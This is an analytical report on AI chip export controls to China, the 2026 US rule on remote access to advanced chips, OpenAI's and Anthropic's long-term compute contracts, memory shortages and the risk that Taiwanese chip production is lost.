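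Few orders followed when Washington reversed the restriction that summer. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). That would buy about 4,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive said large orders "never materialised" and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*.

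The drop looks like the dip that normally follows advance buying, but it doesn't measure how many purchases the companies had moved forward, because Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia at the time. A company that waited in the spring because it correctly expected Washington to relent might still have gone without the chips.

### Two governments and one chip

The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent and has the computing power of six or seven H20s. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began judging each application separately instead of refusing such sales by default.

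Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling H200s to China. Sales must not take production capacity away from American customers, and the number of chips shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the US. The buyer must screen its own customers. An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips to verify their "performance and security", according to the BIS statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Because this testing brings every chip through the US on its way from Taiwan, Washington can charge a 25% tariff on it.

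Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million accelerators to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data from a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. Tencent got approval for all the chips it wanted, including 75,000 from Nvidia. Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

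The 3.4 million figure is a poor guide to what the companies needed, because an application costs little and doesn't commit anyone to paying for the chips. Some of the chips may have been meant for other countries. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German aggregator's summary, reports that BIS refused more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance and Alibaba data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

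Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as an American licence. In December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would want, and considered allowing imports only to companies that also bought Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January, Beijing reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders to prevent a rush of purchases while it decided on a policy.

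The US government can avoid a rush to buy chips before new restrictions only by giving little warning. The Chinese government could avoid one by asking Chinese buyers to wait, because they depend on its goodwill in everything else they do.

Chinese companies waited a long time for H200s. Each purchase needed separate approval from China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In July 2026, officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, roughly 10,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

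### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Another source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months.

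The Hong Kong chips have about three fifths as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and about two thirds as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If the companies could have used them, the chips would have been the largest purchase in this history apart from the memory and dies that Huawei collected.

Most of them probably still belonged to Nvidia rather than to the companies, unless Nvidia waits unusually long to book its sales. Its sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October and less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter before, for a total of less than $3.5 billion. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for at most about 115,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built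 largely for Chinese customers, and many of these may be the same chips.

If so, the "stockpile" in Hong Kong was mostly unsold goods. Chinese companies would not have had the chips or, in most cases, a right to them, so they would have had less protection than a real stockpile of that size would give.

Owning the chips would not have helped the companies much either. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing wanted them to keep most of their US-approved chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity for them. Running all 600,000 chips would take about 1.2 gigawatts.

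The storage rule from the oil literature takes for granted that the owner can get at the goods. For a chip held across a border, the rule needs another term:

expected worth = r × (worth inside the country) + (1 − r) × (worth outside it)

where r is the chance that the chip gets in before it is out of date. The first worth was very high in 2026. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip. (An unlawful trade in restricted chips also exists, and its size is uncertain.) The second worth depends on who owns the chip. Nvidia can probably sell an H200 to someone else, since it is a standard product. A Chinese company that can't power the chip in Hong Kong, and would presumably need American permission to send it elsewhere, has almost nothing if r is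 close to zero.

Waiting is also expensive. If each chip loses $10,000 in value a year, as in the earlier example, 600,000 chips in storage lose about $500 million a month. The work they could have done in that time is worth about the same amount.

On 17 November, r fell further when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The halt also covers chips that Washington has already approved, according to Business Today. Buying a chip that Nvidia still owns now requires the consent of two governments and Nvidia. If a buyer thinks each has an even chance of agreeing, and the three decide independently, r is one in eight.

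The halt probably made little immediate difference. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's limits reflected a reluctance to depend on American technology, and the halt showed that the supply was indeed unreliable. But that unreliability was a reason to take delivery quickly, since chips already running on the mainland on 17 November kept running. The limits also protected few sales of Chinese accelerators in the short term, because Huawei could not meet the demand it already had. The limits make more sense as a long-term policy. Developers who have built their work around Nvidia's software have less reason to adapt it to Huawei's chips, and Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to improve without those developers.

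Chinese companies also looked for products that US export controls still allowed. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of one such product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200. The order was worth more than twice as much as the H20 rush, and the companies had already seen one chip made for the Chinese market stopped after they ordered it.

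### Renting instead of importing

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing capacity abroad. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced accelerators to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because that was a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies built data centres in South-East Asia partly to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

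Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have been able to buy the best chips outright for about a year. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide sales of AI chips. This seems to have left sales to these subsidiaries without a licence requirement until the department closed the gap on 31 May 2026. One industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime. The department did not require data centres to stop using them.

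Renting became harder in early November 2026, when Nvidia told cloud companies to limit their Chinese business, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their accelerators to Chinese customers.

Then a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with China led Chinese companies to expect that Washington would restrict renting too. On 12 November, Reuters reported that they were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could act. The Business Times' version of the story, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, and that some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reservations. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers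 in South-East Asia.

The three sources described discussions and enquiries, not signed capacity contracts, and gave no number of chips. The companies had very little time to go further, because the US released its rule four days later.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS published the interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule also restricts who uses a chip, whereas previous controls dealt only with where it goes. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

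The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 750. It takes fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Data centres that share work count as one.

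DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months instead of two on 760 similar chips. The limit is high enough for a small developer or a university, but anyone who wants to train a leading model abroad will need a licensed data centre.

Customers can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary, because it covers indirect access. It also covers chips installed years ago if their owner starts using them to serve such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to tell its supplier who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.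 That may matter to ByteDance, whose main products depend on them.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers*. Those that do neither may lose access to new American chips. The US can't easily switch off a machine in Malaysia, but this threat gives it leverage because the machine's owner will want to buy more chips.

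The 90-day grace period is longer than those of 2023 and 2025. A developer already renting as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3 could start a similar run on the first day and finish with a month to spare. A reservation made in the week before the rule gave much less protection, because the 90 days are for operators that were already providing the service. A contract for capacity that would start in January appears to need a licence from the beginning.

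Signing a contract before November 2026 gives no exemption either, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording already prohibited the renting, according to National Law Review. A company that relied on the agency's earlier advice may find that hard to accept.

BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their capacity. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips didn't wait for those decisions. Singh reported in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that in late November the sellers told neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to drop all their Chinese customers or lose their supply. This goes well beyond the rule, which allows rentals below the limit. The sellers presumably thought that a little Chinese business wasn't worth the trouble of proving it was below the limit.

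The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for all customers except American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved companies are exempt. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, a repost of reports from the Financial Times and CNBC, says that server makers have told buyers in the four South-East Asian countries that Nvidia will not let their orders ship for now. It also reports that Asian operators have begun offering their capacity to American customers, and that the rent for Nvidia's B300 accelerator fell about 7% in a month.

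A fall of 7% is small for the loss of a whole country's customers, though further falls may follow. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10 to 14% of four times its latest quarterly figure. Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers are already waiting for the chips. If she is right, those customers will get more computing power and Chinese companies will get less, as happened when the US cancelled the H800 orders in 2023.

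Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had sounded fairly confident about the company's chips in 2023, but he said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

### The share that buyers could use

For the H200, the table includes only chips that had entered the mainland. The third row is based on the assumption that the "several" companies with about 10,000 chips each numbered five.

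| Rush | Sought | Usable after the cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, early 2025 | $12 billion to $16 billion | About $4.6 billion | 29 to 38% |
| H200, Tencent only | 75,000 chips | About 10,000 | 13% |
| H200, all Nvidia and AMD applications | 3.4 million chips | Perhaps 50,000 | 1.5% |
| Rented capacity, November 2026 | Not reported | No new large rentals without a licence | Unknown, perhaps close to zero |

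The Tencent row is the fairest comparison with the H20, because Washington granted the company's full request and the number is less likely to be inflated. Even if every licensed chip that Nvidia sold to China in those two quarters was an H200 and reached the mainland, the share in the third row would rise only to about 3%.

The first two rushes yielded almost the same computing power. The 380,000 H20s equal 57,000 H100s, and the 50,000 H200s equal 50,000 H100s. A small part of an H200 order provided about as much computing power as a third of an H20 order, which may explain why companies kept applying for H200s despite having so little success.

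The H20s did best because they were already in the buyers' own data centres when the rule changed. Rented machines that are already running protect a developer from a factory stoppage or a blockade, but much less from a government that can threaten the owner's future chip supply. After 17 February, that protection will depend on how many licences BIS grants. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures.

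## 2025 to 2026: long-term compute contracts of AI developers

American AI developers had been signing capacity contracts for more than a year by November 2026, when some Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity in the few days before the new rule came out. Some of the American contracts run into the mid-2030s. By mid-November, OpenAI had signed for about $730 billion of computing power and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for about $672 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). These totals include both firm commitments and upper limits, and much of the money is for machines not yet built.

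### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

More is known about Anthropic's contracts than OpenAI's, because Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has no public filing, so the terms of its contracts come from suppliers' filings and announcements. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with AMD for six gigawatts of accelerators and one with Broadcom for ten gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. Neither plan gives a total price, and AIStockWire's dollar figure for OpenAI seems to leave both out, since its contracts with other suppliers add up to the whole figure.

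Most of the Anthropic rows below come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). The Google minimum is the higher figure from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). OpenAI's rows for AMD, Broadcom and the memory makers show what the companies announced in October 2025.

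| Developer and counterparty | Size | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years, from 2027 | Signed, cancellation terms undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | $250 billion | No period announced | Signed, cancellation terms undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Amazon | About $138 billion | Several years | Signed, cancellation terms undisclosed |
| OpenAI: CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42 billion | Several years | Partly cancellable |
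| OpenAI: Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Late 2026 to 2029 | Term sheet |
| OpenAI: AMD | 6 gigawatts | From late 2026 | Agreement, in stages |
| OpenAI: Samsung and SK Hynix | Up to 900,000 memory wafers a month | No end date announced | Letters of intent |
| Anthropic: Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases, from 2026 | Binding |
| Anthropic: Google | At least $121 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Binding minimum |
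| Anthropic: Google and other TPU providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Depends on capacity and deployment |
| Anthropic: SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic: Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Binding minimum |
| Anthropic: Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Binding, except for undelivered capacity |
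| Anthropic: Nscale | Up to $45 billion | Into 2033 | Binding, billed on delivery |
| Anthropic: Lambda | About $41 billion | Into 2034 | $35 billion depends on a building lease |
| Anthropic: AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Binding, no fixed sum |

The Amazon figure for OpenAI is what remains of the $248 billion that AIStockWire counts for Amazon after subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion.

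The list is incomplete even for Anthropic. The company has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, which disclosed the deal in its filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' documents and found that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $901 billion. Half of that is estimated rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, and some payments run as late as 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

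Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion six months later. Its commitment to Microsoft grew within weeks from $31 billion in a draft prospectus that the Wall Street Journal saw (as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) to $44.9 billion in the published version.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is probably the largest single contract in physical terms. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that the two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of data centres beyond their first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 4.5 gigawatts would hold four million, a fifth of all the computing power that sellers had delivered worldwide by the end of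 2025. Newer chips would raise the number. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend on all its compute in 2026.

### Who bears a shortage

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the service. If Anthropic had spent only $80 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would have to pay the remaining $30 billion under the "true-up" provision that Mint's *Explained* describes. Anthropic can leave the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

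This protects Amazon if demand for Claude collapses. It protects Anthropic much less in a shortage, because the minimum is a sum of money, not a number of chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting accelerators had risen about 30% that year. After such a rise, $110 billion buys 23% less computing at market prices. Under a fixed price, the supplier would bear the loss instead. Outsiders can't tell how much of this risk Anthropic carries, because it blacked out the price per pod of chips in its published supplier agreements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

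If the chips arrive late or never, the customer can mostly avoid paying for the missing capacity. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, and it pays the British cloud company Nscale only for capacity it has received and accepted. These rights protect the customer's cash but don't supply the computing capacity it needs to train models.

Anthropic rents all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a competitor formerly called xAI. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026. Most of the machines already exist, so a factory stoppage wouldn't take them away. But from early 2027 either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and in a shortage SpaceXAI might well want the machines back even though Anthropic would want to keep them.

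Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year when fully delivered, and SpaceXAI accounts for more than a third of that total.

Prepayment shifts risk towards the customer, who has already paid if delivery fails. Oracle says that the "overwhelming majority" of its recently added contracts involve prepayment, customer-supplied hardware or similar arrangements, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. A customer that supplies its own hardware bears the full risk of a hardware shortage, because Oracle then owes it only a building with power and cooling.

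Some suppliers instead lend money to Anthropic. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest in place of cash rent, enough to cover about a quarter of the rent in the table. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in three parts, each released when Anthropic reaches a set level of computing capacity. A chip shortage that delayed this capacity could therefore also delay the loan, when Anthropic might need cash to find machines elsewhere.

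A war or an embargo can release the supplier from its obligations altogether. Commercial contracts usually have a clause on such events. If a contract for the sale of goods has no such clause, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all US states have adopted, excuses a seller whose delivery has become impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen, or because the seller obeyed a government order. The code's official commentary gives war and embargo as examples of such events. A seller that can still make some of the goods must divide them fairly and reasonably among its customers. It may also set some aside for regular customers who have no contract and for its own needs.

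The code doesn't strictly cover cloud services, and large companies negotiate their own terms. But it shows that a developer whose contract doesn't address the matter should expect a reasonable share of whatever capacity is left. The developer might even remain bound by its minimum commitment, because a supplier with a legal excuse hasn't breached the contract. That depends on contract wording that few people outside the companies have seen.

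A developer would most want priority over other customers. A cloud provider can't promise much of this because its own deliveries depend on companies further up the supply chain. Anthropic told investors that it had not received enough chips on time because TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*.

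Amazon's economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic may slightly protect Anthropic's chip supply, because Amazon would lose money by depriving it of chips. But Amazon and Google also have their own models to run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported Anthropic's warning that the cloud companies could favour those models.

### From the cloud provider to the factory

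AI developers rarely contract directly with chip manufacturers. Microsoft was due to start supplying Anthropic in November 2026 under the contract in the table. Sean reports that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the accelerators it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. If any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic, Anthropic's supply chain ran through Microsoft, a smaller cloud company, a server maker and Nvidia before reaching TSMC and the memory makers.

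Each company in the supply chain decides how much of its customers' commitments to pass on to its own suppliers. Nvidia passes on a lot. In the autumn of 2025, it was committed to buying about $50 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity. Such commitments give suppliers a reason to expand, but Nvidia loses money if it loses those customers, as it did with the H20 chip.

How far ahead a contract must be signed depends on what somebody has to build. Epoch AI estimates these lead times:

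| What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent hundreds or a few thousand accelerators | Almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands | About half a year |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. That is long enough to build a data centre and fill it with chips from existing factories, but too short to upgrade a factory, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Contracts made that far ahead mostly affect whose data centres get the chips. Of the commitments in the table, the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 is the clearest example of an order early enough to make a chipmaker expand, which would increase the world's supply of chips.

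A chipmaker will expand only if it believes the end customer can pay. Oracle's experience suggests how hard it can be to raise money on the strength of a developer's promise. After months of questions from investors, Oracle said on 20 November that it had all the financing it needed for the OpenAI contract. It had just sold $10 billion in shares, after selling $20 billion earlier, and borrowed $10 billion at interest rates of 7 to 8.5%. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) reports that Oracle is also counting on credit from its vendors. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. TSMC would have to bet on such customers for longer than Oracle does, because a factory takes many years to earn back its cost.

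Epoch AI predicted that investors would therefore proceed in steps, building some capacity, seeing what it earned and then deciding whether to build more. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute would add about a year to lead times and slow growth further. Anthropic's minimum commitments almost quintupled in six months, but the contracts still divide the investment into steps. Lenders release money at milestones, Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver, and most of the Lambda deal lapses if Lambda fails to secure a building.

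### Memory

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, which planned to raise their output towards 900,000 memory wafers a month. Press estimates put that at about 40% of the world's production of DRAM, the type of memory used to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The 900,000 wafers a month were far more than OpenAI could have used soon. If each wafer yields 25 finished stacks of HBM and each accelerator needs eight, that would be enough for 2.8 million accelerators a month. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, those would need 5.6 gigawatts of new data centre space every month, three times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. The letters also covered ordinary memory, which servers need too, but that falls far short of explaining the difference. The figure makes more sense as a distant target, or as a way of telling memory makers that they could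 safely expand.

Ordinary memory became scarce and much more expensive over the following months. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so it could serve larger customers. It also said it had agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026 and was discussing multiyear contracts.

The letters can't have caused the shortage by using up memory, because they weren't orders. Accelerator makers were already buying more HBM, which takes roughly three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory and so leaves less for other memory. The letters may have worsened the shortage by frightening other buyers into ordering early. I find this plausible, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of already growing demand.

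Buyers may have been ordering the same memory twice. If OpenAI reserves memory for its future machines while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom reserve memory for the accelerators they will sell to OpenAI, a memory maker may count the demand for one machine twice. Buyers can also inflate a letter of intent at almost no cost, and the rationing game predicts the worst exaggeration under that condition.

Memory makers were selling everything they made at rising prices, which is evidence against large-scale double ordering, because duplicate orders that are later cancelled don't produce sales. Buyers who agree a price and volume in advance also have less room to exaggerate their needs than those who sign a letter of intent. Buyers may still have purchased more than they currently needed, which would raise prices just as much and become visible only when they stopped buying to use up their stocks.

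AIStockWire excludes data centre leases from its $1.57 trillion total because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing, so the same money could be counted twice. Adding up announced gigawatts can count the same capacity twice for the same reason.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the HBM shortage could worsen if large customers or competitors locked in capacity early, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣！警告台積電供應風險 自爆曾受影響*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic is itself a large customer, with about $900 billion of commitments, so it poses the same risk to other buyers.

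### Growth or protection?

The simplest explanation for the contracts is that the developers expect to need the computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and the company says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. At least two thirds of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

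The commitments look less extravagant next to Anthropic's revenue growth. Its five biggest deals would cost $103 billion a year when delivered, while its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Another quarter of growth at the same 47% would bring revenue to about $100 billion a year. The danger is that growth stops, because customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business as of June and many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

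Developers want so much capacity because they expect growth, and they make firm commitments to it partly because computing is scarce. If there were plenty of spare machines, they could rent more as customers arrived. Anthropic says that when demand exceeds its capacity it buys computing at short notice, which "typically carries a higher cost per unit". Reserving early helps it avoid some of those purchases and the risk of finding nothing to rent.

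The length of the contracts is a poor measure of how worried the developers are, because a minimum spending commitment that runs to 2036 mainly protects Amazon. A buyer who fears a shortage in 2027 wants machines before then and gains nothing from owing money nine years later. Developers presumably accept the long terms to get a supplier to build.

The developers would have ordered a lot of capacity 12 to 18 months ahead even if they had been sure that supply would continue, because data centres take that long to build. Most of these contracts are therefore not advance buying in the strict sense. The shortage has perhaps made developers somewhat hastier and more willing to accept terms that suit the supplier.

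Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that any "military conflict, tariffs and trade restrictions, economic coercion, blockade, natural disaster" affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips, possibly for years. It added that factories elsewhere might not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. The warning was one item in more than 90 pages of risk factors, which also cover AI-specific taxes and copyright lawsuits, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Companies list such risks so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned, so the warning is poor evidence that the risk influenced what Anthropic bought.

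The purchases suggest that the risk of a blockade had little influence. Anthropic uses four families of accelerators, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. This is good protection if one supplier has a design problem, raises prices or decides to favour its own models, but not if TSMC, on which all four depend, is lost. A developer preparing for a blockade would care much less about variety and much more about having machines installed early.

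### Do the contracts deny capacity to rivals?

Another possible explanation is that developers sign for capacity to keep it from each other. While factories can't make more chips, any capacity one developer reserves is unavailable to the others, whether or not that was the intention. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply and the 30% rise in rental prices.

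Evidence of intent would be capacity that a developer had paid for and left idle, or a contract that barred the supplier from serving competitors. Anthropic's complaint that it never has enough computing capacity suggests the opposite, although a company about to sell shares has an incentive to make its product sound scarce.

Take-or-pay contracts are also a poor way to keep computing capacity from rivals. If Anthropic used less of Amazon's cloud than it had promised, it would pay the difference, and Amazon could still rent the unused machines to OpenAI unless it had set them aside for Anthropic alone. Owning chips or leasing them outright, as Anthropic does with Broadcom's TPUs, would work better, but idle chips lose value quickly.

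SpaceXAI rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, a competitor that badly wanted it. SpaceXAI could have withheld the machines by doing nothing, but the rent was probably worth more to it than the harm this would have done to Anthropic.

The OpenAI memory letters are the most suspicious case, since they specified far more memory than OpenAI needed in an industry with only three large suppliers. But a letter of intent doesn't oblige Samsung to refuse other customers, so OpenAI would have had to buy the memory to keep it from rivals.

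Denial of compute to competitors could become a more serious possibility as the leading developers grow. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, which is too little to corner the market. As a naive illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Well before then, if either company reserved more than it needed, smaller developers could have almost nowhere else to get compute.

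### If the factory is lost

If chip production in Taiwan stopped on 1 January 2027, and deliveries had kept to schedule until then, Anthropic would have all its SpaceXAI capacity, the Amazon machines already running and the first of its Broadcom TPUs. OpenAI would have Abilene, which Oracle describes as nearly complete, and perhaps the first racks at Oracle's next site in Shackelford County, where handover was due to begin in the last weeks of 2026. Chips already packaged and out of Taiwan would add a little more.

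Most of the other capacity in the table would exist only in contracts. AMD's first chips for Anthropic are due in 2027 and the additional TPUs from 2028, while most of Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts has yet to be built. Of the $895 billion that Anthropic had committed by early November, only $70 billion, or 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Some of the later payments are for machines that would already be running, but a large part is for chips that TSMC would no longer be able to make.

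A contract could still have helped if it had led someone to build a factory outside Taiwan in time. But given the lead times above, a factory opening in early 2027 would have needed its orders in 2022 or 2023, before any of these contracts existed. When production resumed, the contracts would give their holders a claim on early output, though TSMC's other customers would have claims too.

Until then, cash might be more useful to Anthropic than its contracts. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It wouldn't owe Microsoft or Nscale for capacity they didn't deliver, so it could spend more on machines that other people were already using. At the full SpaceXAI rate of $3.1 billion a month, that money would last about three and a half years, but SpaceXAI could raise the price or give its 90 days' notice long before it ran out.

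## Preparing for a conflict over Taiwan: what can be stored and what has been

TSMC still has to make the chips for OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever contracts the two companies have signed. It makes nearly all leading-edge accelerators, according to an overview that Epoch AI updated on 18 November 2026, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Huawei is the main exception, but it built many of its Ascend chips around TSMC dies.

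Accelerators depend on Taiwan more than chips in general do. Taiwan had about 70% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, The Asset reports, so a carmaker that lost its Taiwanese supplier could seek chips from at least a few factories elsewhere, but an accelerator designer would lose both its dies and its CoWoS packaging.

### The odds of an invasion or blockade

The year mentioned most often is 2027. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be prepared to invade by then. Being prepared doesn't commit China to invading, so the date alone is a poor forecast.

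The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Its author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet accordingly. The post gives Xi's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026, and the odds will have changed since.

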